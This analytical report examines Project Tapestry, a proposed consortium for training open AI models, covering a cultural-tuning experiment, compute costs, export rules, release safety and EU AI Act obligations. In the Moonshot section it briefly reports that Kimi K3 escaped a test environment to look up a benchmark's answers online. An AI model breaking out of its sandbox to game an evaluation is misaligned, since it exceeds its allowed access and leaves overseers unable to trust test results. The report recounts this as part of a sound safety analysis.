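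Researchers can place a model on the map by giving it the same questions and checking how likely it is to choose each answer. Suppose a question has three answers with values of −1 (traditional), 0 and 1 (secular), and the model gives them probabilities $p$ of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Its score is

$$\sum_i p_i v_i = 0.5(-1) + 0.3(0) + 0.2(1) = -0.3$$

If tuning changes the probabilities to 55, 30 and 15 per cent, the score falls to −0.4. The model has moved towards the traditional end, but its most likely answer is unchanged, so a user who always receives that answer would notice no difference.

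The map also shows averages, so Egypt has one position on it even though Egyptians disagree about religion, family and politics. A model that gave every Egyptian the average answer would be stereotyping them. A government could also tune a model towards the values it wants its citizens to have, which would leave them with no more control than they had over a foreign model.

### What the cultural tuning experiment found

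The AI Alliance reported in September, under the heading "What didn't work", that continued pretraining on "culturally grounded data" had changed how a model answered surveys about values but had not significantly changed its behaviour in open-ended use. The details probably come from an experiment that the user jneums (2026) submitted to the project in June as *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*.

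In the main version, jneums further trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, on Arabic Wikipedia. One copy was trained on articles about law, religion, family, civic life and ethics. The other was a control, trained on a similar amount of Arabic about subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics to measure how much training on any Arabic text would change the model. Both copies then answered ten survey questions in Arabic, each worded in at least three ways.

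Before the experiment, jneums set three conditions for success. The first copy had to move at least 0.05 towards Egypt's position on the map. Its lead over the second copy had to be at least twice the spread between repeated runs. The first copy also had to keep its general knowledge. After run 5, jneums added a fourth condition, that the copy still refuse harmful requests.

There were eleven runs, and jneums changed the set-up between them. The most informative were:

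| Run | Set-up | Lead over neutral text | Lead ÷ spread | All conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chat model, one set of articles | +0.080 | 7.3 | No |
| 6 | Chat model, newly collected articles | −0.008 | −0.3 | No |
| 7 | Chat model, four samples of articles | +0.040 | 0.9 | No |
| 9 | Chat model, more text and steadier training | +0.088 | 2.9 | No |
| 10 | Base model, one set of articles | +0.032 | 3.0 | Yes |
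| 11 | Base model, four samples of articles | +0.051 | 3.0 | No |

Run 5 appeared to be a clear success, but its spread came from repeating the training on the same articles, so it did not show how much the result depended on the choice of articles. In run 11, jneums therefore collected new articles and drew four samples. The lead held on the base model, which had not yet been tuned as an assistant, but disappeared on the chat model. The test as a whole failed because the base model moved only 0.039 towards Egypt.

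This is fairly good evidence of a small effect on survey answers. It is weaker than it looks from the figure of 3.0, because jneums drew each of the four samples from the same pool and took up to 70 per cent of it, so any two samples probably shared more than half their text. One success after eleven attempts with different set-ups could also be luck. The move of 0.039 is less than 2 per cent of the distance between Egypt and Sweden in an early version of the scale, where they were about 2.1 apart.

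To test behaviour, jneums gave the model practical situations and had it write what it would do. A second program matched each reply to the closest action on a list that included deferring to one's elders and deciding for oneself. In run 5, neither kind of Arabic text shifted the model's behaviour. In run 10, the base model's behaviour moved 0.067 towards Egypt, slightly more than its survey answers did, but that run used only one set of articles. These results are mixed, and the Alliance's cautious summary of them is fair.

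Survey answers might change more easily than behaviour because the survey score registers small changes in probability, as in the example above, while a written reply may stay the same. The program that sorted the replies could also have missed subtle differences. Encyclopaedia articles about Islamic law or the family describe customs from the outside and contain few examples of how an Egyptian would advise a friend or settle an argument, so a model could learn about the customs without learning to behave accordingly. Each copy was also trained on very little text, at most about 800,000 tokens, while a national site would train on billions.

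In several early runs, instructing the unmodified model to answer as an Egyptian moved its survey answers further than the extra training did. By run 9 the two methods were about equal, and in run 10 training was slightly ahead. An institution can write such an instruction for any downloaded model in a minute, so cultural tuning is worth the expense only if it works clearly better.

Larger models built for a particular region have had similar trouble. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared Indian and global models on values, using the World Values Survey and another international opinion survey, and on practices, using two sets of questions about everyday customs. The Indian models were no closer to Indian values and practices than the global ones. Fluency in a language evidently does not give a model the outlook of the people who speak it. This supports Tapestry's view that current models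 lack something, but it also suggests that local ownership and local text may not be enough to provide it.

Merging could make it harder to preserve each site's cultural tuning. If an Egyptian site moves the model's score on one axis to −0.3 and a Swedish site moves it to +0.3, averaging may bring it back to about zero. jneums's code includes a test of whether cultures stay distinct through several merges, but it had run only on a toy model at the time of submission. Until somebody runs it on a real model, members would be wise to do their cultural tuning on their own derivatives, after the last merge.

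### What would count as success

A ministry cares about particular tasks, so a position on a map of values is a poor target for it. For example, a doctor might ask a clinic's assistant for help with a dying patient whose family does not want the patient told. A useful Egyptian derivative would draw on the law, the hospital's rules and how local families usually handle this, and would still take account of what this patient wants. The ministry could learn almost nothing about whether a model can do this from its answers to ten questions about God and petitions.

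The consortium could collect a few hundred such situations from people who deal with them and have local readers judge the models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. The readers should differ in age, region and religion. They would compare the tuned derivative with the same base model given a good instruction, and with a copy trained on neutral text in the same language. If two models were equally good, each would win about half the time. With 400 independent judgements, chance alone would rarely push the tuned model above 55 per cent, so winning 60 per cent would be convincing evidence that it was better.

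The result should hold for newly collected training text and for a second country, and the code already includes a survey in Vietnamese. The derivative should also keep its general knowledge and its refusals. In run 9, the chat model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100 to 88 per cent after cultural training, which was the only condition it failed. The base model in run 10 showed no such loss, so jneums concluded that the drop came from further training weakening the chat model's earlier safety tuning, not from the articles. A member that starts from a chat model may have to repeat that safety tuning itself.

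## Whether a federation can afford a frontier model

One volunteer could afford to tune a 4-billion-weight model on Arabic encyclopaedia articles, but pretraining a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months. The AI Alliance says of Project Tapestry that "the science is ready. What remains is coordination." That assumes the members have enough chips and money between them, which can be checked roughly.

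### How much computing a training run takes

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations (single multiplications or additions) in a training run as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, the chips multiply every weight by a number and add the result to a total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights and a trillion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10²² operations, the same figure that Epoch AI gives. If a model uses only some of its weights at a time, $N$ counts only those in use.

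BharatGen, the Indian member of Tapestry's consortium, has secured 13,640 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Analytics India Magazine's *BharatGen’s ‘Recipe’ for Building a Trillion Parameters Indic Model*. If all of them worked on one training run, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum), they would together do about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ a second.

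| Training run | Weights in use | Tokens | Operations | Time on 13,640 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 day |
| Marin's 535-billion-weight model, as planned | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 days |
| A 70-billion-weight model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 days |
| A model that uses as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 40 days |
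| A run of 10²⁷ operations | – | – | 10²⁷ | nearly 6 years |

These times cover only the final pretraining run. A lab also needs computing power for experiments, failed attempts and reinforcement learning. Even so, BharatGen's chips would be enough for a serious model, and perhaps for one built like today's best open models.

They would not be enough for the largest training runs. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used about 1,000 times as much computing as the largest models trained over the internet, or up to 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI found that the computing used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 used about ten times as much as Grok 4, so 10²⁷ operations is a low estimate for training a frontier model now.

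### BharatGen's chips, money and models

BharatGen is a nonprofit consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Das (2025) reported in *BharatGen is highest-funded AI entity with $112-mn grant* that the Indian government had approved BharatGen's use of 13,642 Nvidia chips for 12 months. The grant was worth ₹988 crore ($112 million), mostly in access to chips.

BharatGen may never have had all those chips at once. The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme behind the grant, mainly subsidises chips that approved users rent from private cloud companies. Of the 33,099 chips those companies had committed, the programme had assigned 12,638, and users were running 7,418, according to figures that The Economic Times took from a letter to the companies and the website veda.ng relayed. The programme had therefore assigned fewer chips in total than BharatGen's approved share. Telecom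 Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) likewise reported in March that only a fifth of the chips were in use, and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The programme may have assigned more since.

In the government's May 2025 tender, the lowest price for an H100 on a monthly contract was ₹134 an hour, about $1.50. At that price, renting 13,640 chips for a year would cost about $180 million, so the grant would cover a little over seven months. BharatGen would need other money or a lower price to keep them all for the full 12 months. If the 12 months began when the government announced the grant, they ended in September 2026, just as Tapestry finished its first training runs.

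*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), an August story from the news agency ANI, reported that the programme had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects. BharatGen's 13,640 chips would use that up in 28 days. But the total may not include BharatGen's grant, because the story lists the 20 foundation-model projects separately.

BharatGen's published models are small. Param-1, a bilingual model, has 2.9 billion weights and was trained on 5 trillion tokens (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). All 13,640 chips working together could repeat that run in under five hours. Param2, which BharatGen launched in February 2026, has 17 billion weights, uses only some of them at a time and supports 22 Indian languages. BharatGen aims to build a model with a trillion weights, but its head, Rishi Bal, told Analytics India Magazine that it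 would spend the first 12 months building a research community.

*From Proposals to Products*, Sachdeva's review of the Indian programme, gives no test scores for Param2 but does give them for a model from Sarvam AI, an Indian company that also received subsidised chips. Sarvam's 106-billion-weight model scored 90.6 per cent on MMLU, the exam-style test on which Covenant-72B scored 67.1, and was competitive with OpenAI's open model of similar size. Under its reported deal, Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months at a total price of about $28 million, of which the government paid 40 per cent. A single company with less than a third as many chips as BharatGen was promised could therefore build a respectable model, though not a frontier one.

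### What the other members have promised

The AI Alliance's main page on Tapestry lists the members but not how many chips or how much money they have committed. BharatGen's allocation does not count as a pledge to Tapestry, because the government approved it for India's own models. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who works on BharatGen at IIT Bombay, told Analytics India Magazine, "We are building our sovereign AI stack."

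Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that rate, Amazon spends the equivalent of BharatGen's whole grant every four and a half hours. The comparison overstates the consortium's disadvantage, because much of the companies' money pays for computers that serve customers, while a consortium that only trains a model could leave its members to pay for their own use of it.

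The cost of one training run is a fairer comparison. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the cost of training Grok 4 at $480 million, without salaries, and projected past growth forward:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster of chips | $3.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

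If forty members split the cost of the projected 2027 training run equally, each would pay $70 million, less than India gave BharatGen. The actual cost could be several times higher. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026. A consortium would also have to pay for engineers and experiments.

Members could also pool enough chips. Forty members with 13,640 H100s each would have about 546,000, more than the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI attributed to one of the largest data centres in late 2025. These could complete 10²⁷ operations in 53 days if splitting the training across sites caused no loss of efficiency. Pooling could therefore pay for a very large run, but it would take about forty contributions the size of BharatGen's, and the consortium has not yet announced any of that size.

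### How far training over the internet can grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training a frontier-scale model over the internet was probably technically feasible, but doubted that the networks doing this kind of training could find enough chips. These networks' largest training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculated that if both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in five and a half years.

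To see whether the networks could keep growing that fast, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pooled strangers' computers. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A training network of that size could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's computers cost about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these cases, Epoch AI estimated that training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it did not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

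Growth seems to have slowed since then. A 20-fold increase would have led to a run of more than 10²⁴ operations by the end of 2026, even starting from INTELLECT-1, or about 10²⁵ starting from the top of Epoch AI's range. Covenant-72B, the largest run by a commercial network described above, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Tapestry has some advantages over these networks, because a national computing centre can contribute thousands of chips and stay connected for months. Splitting the work would still make training less efficient. Epoch AI calculated from experiments by Charles and colleagues that going from one group of chips to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computing by a third, and that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a single data centre. The same extrapolation suggests that forty sites would need about twice as much, so the 53-day run would take three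 and a half months. The extra computing needed could be less for a large model, or more if the sites' data differ.

The largest companies can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a training run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

### The free models a consortium has to beat

To be useful, a consortium must offer something better than the models anyone can already download for free, but it does not have to match the best closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago closed models reached the scores of the best open models. For each open model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

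On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the day of measurement. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the lag will grow until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private.

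Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI found that, on its own index, the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 tests, found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so an institution with an unusual task should probably expect a gap closer to 8–10 months.

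Even a ten-month lag is a demanding standard for Tapestry. If members spent $2 billion and finished a year behind the frontier, most of them could have had a stronger general model for free. Their own model would be worth the money only if it was clearly better at something that developers of the free models neglect.

Improving a free model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Training a model the size of K3.1 Pro on another trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 32 hours on BharatGen's chips. Memory would be a bigger obstacle than time. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, even inactive ones, so a site would need some 560 H100s just to hold all 2.8 trillion weights. Tapestry plans to train the whole model at every site, so a university with 64 chips could not take part. It could help train a 70-billion-weight model, which would fit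 on 14 chips. The consortium will have to choose between a strong starting model and one that smaller members can help to train.

### Whether data, falling costs or specialisation can replace scale

Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, make the fullest case that countries without the largest budgets can reach the frontier together. They write for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but cannot keep up alone. Such a country must now either depend on foreign models or do without them and fall behind. A model costs the same to train however many people use it, which is a reason to share the cost of training but not the cost of running it.

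By their figures, the bridge powers are far behind. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 79,000 between them. At the speed assumed above, a single run of 10²⁷ operations would take those six countries a year if they used all their chips. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which together could do the same work in two months if they opened on time and dropped other work. Each would be a very large site of the kind favoured by the blueprint, which proposes a few core facilities, fewer than one per member country, because it expects concentrated computing to keep some advantage. Tapestry's plan to train at every member's site does not follow from this case for pooling.

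The blueprint does not assume that its members will match American or Chinese spending at first. It suggests betting on new methods, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral as labs that came close to the frontier for less money. Both are single companies that could choose a design and pursue it, whereas a consortium would have to agree on which idea to use for the large training run.

The blueprint makes more cautious claims about data than Tapestry's founders do. It says that most of the data needed to train frontier models is already public, and that the expensive part is paying experts to label examples and write good answers. Members could share that cost. BharatGen's experience also suggests that private archives will add quality more than quantity. It sent teams to the state of Madhya Pradesh to persuade publishers and radio stations to contribute, and Bal said that this "may not give us trillions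 of tokens". Such material could greatly improve a model's Hindi, but the data for mathematics and programming comes from elsewhere, so it is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing in those subjects.

Falling costs make a fixed standard easier to reach. If the cost of training a model as good as Grok 4 halves every year, it would fall from $480 million in 2025 to $120 million in 2027, about the size of BharatGen's grant. By then, though, labs will probably have given away better models, as they already do. Epoch AI expects more efficient methods and chips to keep decentralised training runs from falling too far behind, and a consortium that can accept some lag can reasonably hope for this.

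Specialised models are the most convincing substitute for a frontier model. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that companies will increasingly use open models to automate repetitive tasks, and that this will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. A model that summarises discharge letters in Khmer, for example, does not need to prove theorems. However, Interconnects has observed that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Specialised models therefore suit work that stays the same. A single hospital can often produce one by tuning a free model, but a consortium has more to offer for languages with little public text.

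These substitutes support a cheaper project, in which members improve an existing model in the languages and fields they know best, but none supports Tapestry's goal of outperforming every other model.

### American chips and export rules

Pooling money does not remove the members' dependence on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that their plan assumes continued access to computing, which in practice means chips produced by US companies. Sachdeva makes a similar point about India, where every foundation model the government has selected is being trained on imported chips. Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) reports a promise to expand the national pool by half, but a larger pool of imported chips would leave India just as exposed to a change in US export policy.

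Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also restricted remote use of advanced AI chips. It now requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import.

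The rule would matter to a consortium that lent chips across borders. If a Chinese company joined and the other members let it train models on a large cluster in Malaysia, the cluster's owner might need an American licence, even if the owner, the consortium and the project's purpose had nothing to do with the United States. Tapestry's basic design carries less risk, because each site trains on its own machines and exchanges only weights. Tapestry lists no Chinese company as a member, so the rule probably does not affect it today. Its lawyers should still find out whether a joint run counts as supplying computing power to every participant.

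The rule could also affect Tapestry through the models it hopes to build on. In November, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. If they are right, a consortium that started from one of Moonshot's Kimi models would have more time to improve it before a successor appeared, but would also wait longer for a newer model to build on.

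## Safety and legal responsibility when a model has many makers

If a consortium found the chips and money for a frontier model, it would have to decide whether to publish the weights. A strong open model can help a hospital summarise its discharge letters and can also help somebody break into the hospital's computers. Nobody can take back weights once they are public. A single lab faces the same decision, but its managers can make it quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible.

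### Concentrated power and irreversible release

People who favour shared open development worry most about who controls AI. "No single company or country should determine who can build on it," LeCun said in an AI Alliance announcement in June. A US order that month barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models was a good example of what worries them. The order also prompted calls in India for independent AI infrastructure, according to Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Ganesh Ramakrishnan of BharatGen told the magazine that Indians can and must control, among other things, the data, the training process and "the values embedded in post-training".

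Many open models might also make faults easier to find, because outsiders can examine public weights without the developer's permission. Derivatives made by Project Tapestry's members would provide less of this benefit than the same number of independently trained models. They would all inherit the faults of one base model, and outsiders could not inspect the private records that helped to train it.

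Critics worry more about what happens after a release. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that the developer of a hosted model can still monitor its use, change it, limit access or take it offline. The developer can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. Hosts can also screen requests and answers with separate filters, but anyone who runs the weights can leave these out. Further tuning can also remove the model's trained refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

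Both sides are concerned with a company's power to cut off access to its model. A company that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a foreign hospital, and its government can order it to do so. If the company publishes the weights, no one has that power.

Critics can reply to LeCun that the argument about concentrated power does not by itself require a public release, because institutions could share control without one. Forty members could each hold the weights, host the model for their own users and screen requests, so no single company could cut the others off. Project Tapestry would have to change its plans to do this, because it has promised open models.

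Supporters can reasonably argue that releasing a model that trails the best open ones adds little danger, since anyone can already download a similar model. That argument would fail for a model that met Tapestry's goal of outperforming every other, because publishing it would give attackers a more capable model than any they could already download. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones. Withholding a frontier model might therefore delay attackers by only a few months, but software companies could use that time to fix flaws.

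### What Moonshot could decide alone

Moonshot treated the same risk very differently in its two most recent releases. Forkast reports that British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, and that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

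K3 was far from the most dangerous model available. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2, another open model, scored 24 per cent. K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is uncertain because it comes from this one benchmark. In August, when the weights were already public, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

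Moonshot was more careful with K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) set its decision to remove cyberattack material from the training data against rising concern about autonomous hacking. The scores that Constantin gives from Moonshot's own hacking test show how much the removal achieved:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
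| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |

The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, and an attacker who wants a slightly better tool can download DeepSeek's. The effect may have been modest partly because K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If Moonshot filtered only the later training data, the model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

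Moonshot could choose the data, train a second version and publish the comparison without anyone else's agreement. For the same reason, nobody outside the company could have stopped it from leaving the material in the data.

### The same decision in a consortium

If Project Tapestry's members wanted to keep cyberattack material out of their next base model, they would still inherit the filtering choices of the lab that made their starting model. Core staff could filter the shared text collection, but each site would have to filter its own records because nobody else may read them. The listed duties of the AI Alliance's provisional group for data rules include licensing, origin and quality, but not dangerous content.

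The consortium could write one filtering program for every site to run locally, but members might disagree about what it should remove. For example, defenders want a model to learn from a national cyber-defence agency's incident reports because they explain how attacks work. Measuring the filter's effect the way Moonshot did would also cost far more, since all the sites would have to train twice, once with the material and once without. Otherwise, they would have to rely on a comparison between smaller models.

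Project Tapestry's *Work Groups* makes another provisional group responsible for safety tests, certification criteria, audit evidence and "release gates", which are checks a model must pass before release. In the document's diagram of the development process, this evaluation comes after members have adapted the base model and before they put their models to use. Every site would already have a copy of the base by then, so the core should also test each new base straight after the merge, before sending it out.

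Neither that document nor the AI Alliance's main page on the project gives a test score or other finding that would block a release. The Alliance's list of conditions for moving from one stage of the roadmap to the next also omits safety. The prototype's quality threshold does not ensure safety, since an update can make a model both better at predicting text and more dangerous.

The clearest numerical limit comes from the cultural tuning experiment, in which the contributor jneums allowed the model's refusal rate for harmful requests to fall by at most 10 percentage points. This limit applied only to that experiment and does not bind the project. The check compared only how likely the model was to begin its answer with a refusal or with agreement, so it did not measure how much help a determined attacker would get.

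A more useful threshold would compare a new base with what anyone can already download. For instance, if a base had solved clearly more than DeepSeek's 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test in October, the consortium could have held it back until outside testers had examined it. This would fit the supporters' argument that a release adds little danger if equally capable models are already public. But several developers could each slightly exceed the last public model and together raise the threshold a long way, so the consortium would also need some fixed limits.

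Suppose the tests went badly and Tapestry's planned board voted not to publish. The vote would not be enough to keep the model secret, because the design gives every site a complete copy of the base at the start of each round. If each of forty sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights or losing them to thieves, the chance of at least one leak would be

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

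A single-site lab with the same security would have a 1 per cent chance. The real chances are unknown and would vary between sites, but a consortium is plainly riskier than a single lab in this respect. The consortium could reduce the risk by setting strict security rules, or by testing a smaller model trained on the same data before sending out the large one.

More members would also help with testing. Hindi and Vietnamese speakers can look for dangerous answers in languages that a lab in California or Beijing might barely check, and a reviewer from another institution has less reason to overlook a problem that would delay the launch. A large membership therefore makes a release safer if any member can stop it, but more dangerous if any member can publish the model alone.

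### When a derivative causes harm

The AI Alliance expects members to do their own safety work on derivatives. It promises on its launch page that the values members choose will "never leak into the shared global base". This keeps one member's politics out of the others' models, but when a member fixes a safety problem in its derivative, the others get the fix only if that member shares it. A single lab's tuned release at least gives every user the same safety training to start from.

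Testing only the base model, as developers usually do, is not enough either. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that harmless tuning changed their safety behaviour unpredictably. In one extreme run of the cultural tuning experiment, three copies trained on neutral Arabic articles refused 62 per cent of harmful requests on average, down from 100 per cent before training. Most of the drop came from one copy that had stopped working properly.

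A health ministry that tunes the shared base would therefore have to test its version itself. If that version recommended a dangerous dose, the ministry would be the obvious one to hold responsible, since it chose to give the model to doctors. But the cause might be a fault in the base, or bad records from another member's hospital. The ministry could not investigate those records without their owner's help, so the consortium's contracts should specify who must investigate, who must warn the other members and who pays.

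### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The rules apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even for free. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the coordinator, although it may be the consortium itself in some cases.

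The provider's duties depend on how open the model is and how risky the law presumes it to be:

| Kind of general-purpose model | Main duties of the provider |
|---|---|
| Not open source | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| Open source, without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
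| With systemic risk, open source or not | All the duties in the first row, plus test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

A model poses "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Rules that rely on counting compute are harder to apply when training is spread over many sites.

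A model counts as open source only if its weights are public and its licence lets people use, change and share it freely. The guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses, so Apache 2.0 would qualify but Kimi K3's terms probably would not.

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Before release, signatories must write a safety and security framework covering what triggers an evaluation, which risks they consider and how they will reduce them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A consortium that signed would have to make many of the testing decisions that Tapestry has not yet published. The Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could be many times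 a small nonprofit's annual budget.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. As a guide, the Commission says this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the number of weights in use stays the same, that means training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The modifier's duties cover only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk.

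### A base from three countries and a national derivative

Suppose sites in the three countries that took part in Tapestry's September runs (India, Australia and the United States) adapt a model with 70 billion weights that another developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The AI Alliance's American nonprofit runs the core and offers the adapted model to Europeans under Apache 2.0. Doing all the training outside the EU does not affect whether the EU's AI Act applies.

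If the three sites together added 2 trillion tokens, they would have done 13 per cent as much training as the original developer, and under the Commission's guide the consortium would not become a provider. If they added 6 trillion instead, it would become one, and the nonprofit, as coordinator, would probably have to take on a provider's duties. The total training would then be about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold for systemic risk, so the open-source exemption would apply. The nonprofit would still have to publish a summary of the training content, and it would need the Indian and Australian sites to describe records that the nonprofit had never seen.

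The consortium would lose the exemption if it trained a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro from scratch, which would take roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. But if it added a trillion tokens to K3.1 Pro, it would do only about 3 per cent as much training as Moonshot probably did. Under a literal reading of the guide, the consortium would then have no provider's duties for a model well above the systemic-risk threshold, even though merging data from three countries might have changed the model's behaviour. A careful consortium would test such a model as if the duties applied.

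Suppose Estonia's health ministry tunes the 70-billion-weight base on 10 billion tokens of medical text. This is less than a thousandth of the original training, so the ministry would not become the provider of a general-purpose model. It would still be responsible for the system it built, and its duties would depend on what the system was for. It would probably have few duties if the system summarised discharge letters. But deciding which emergency patients a doctor sees first is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, for which the EU is phasing in requirements that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

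The Act does not decide who compensates an injured patient. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sold a medical product containing the shared base could be liable for a defect that came from the base, while the nonprofit that published the base might not be. Before selling the product, the company would want to see the consortium's test results and its records of which updates went into the model.
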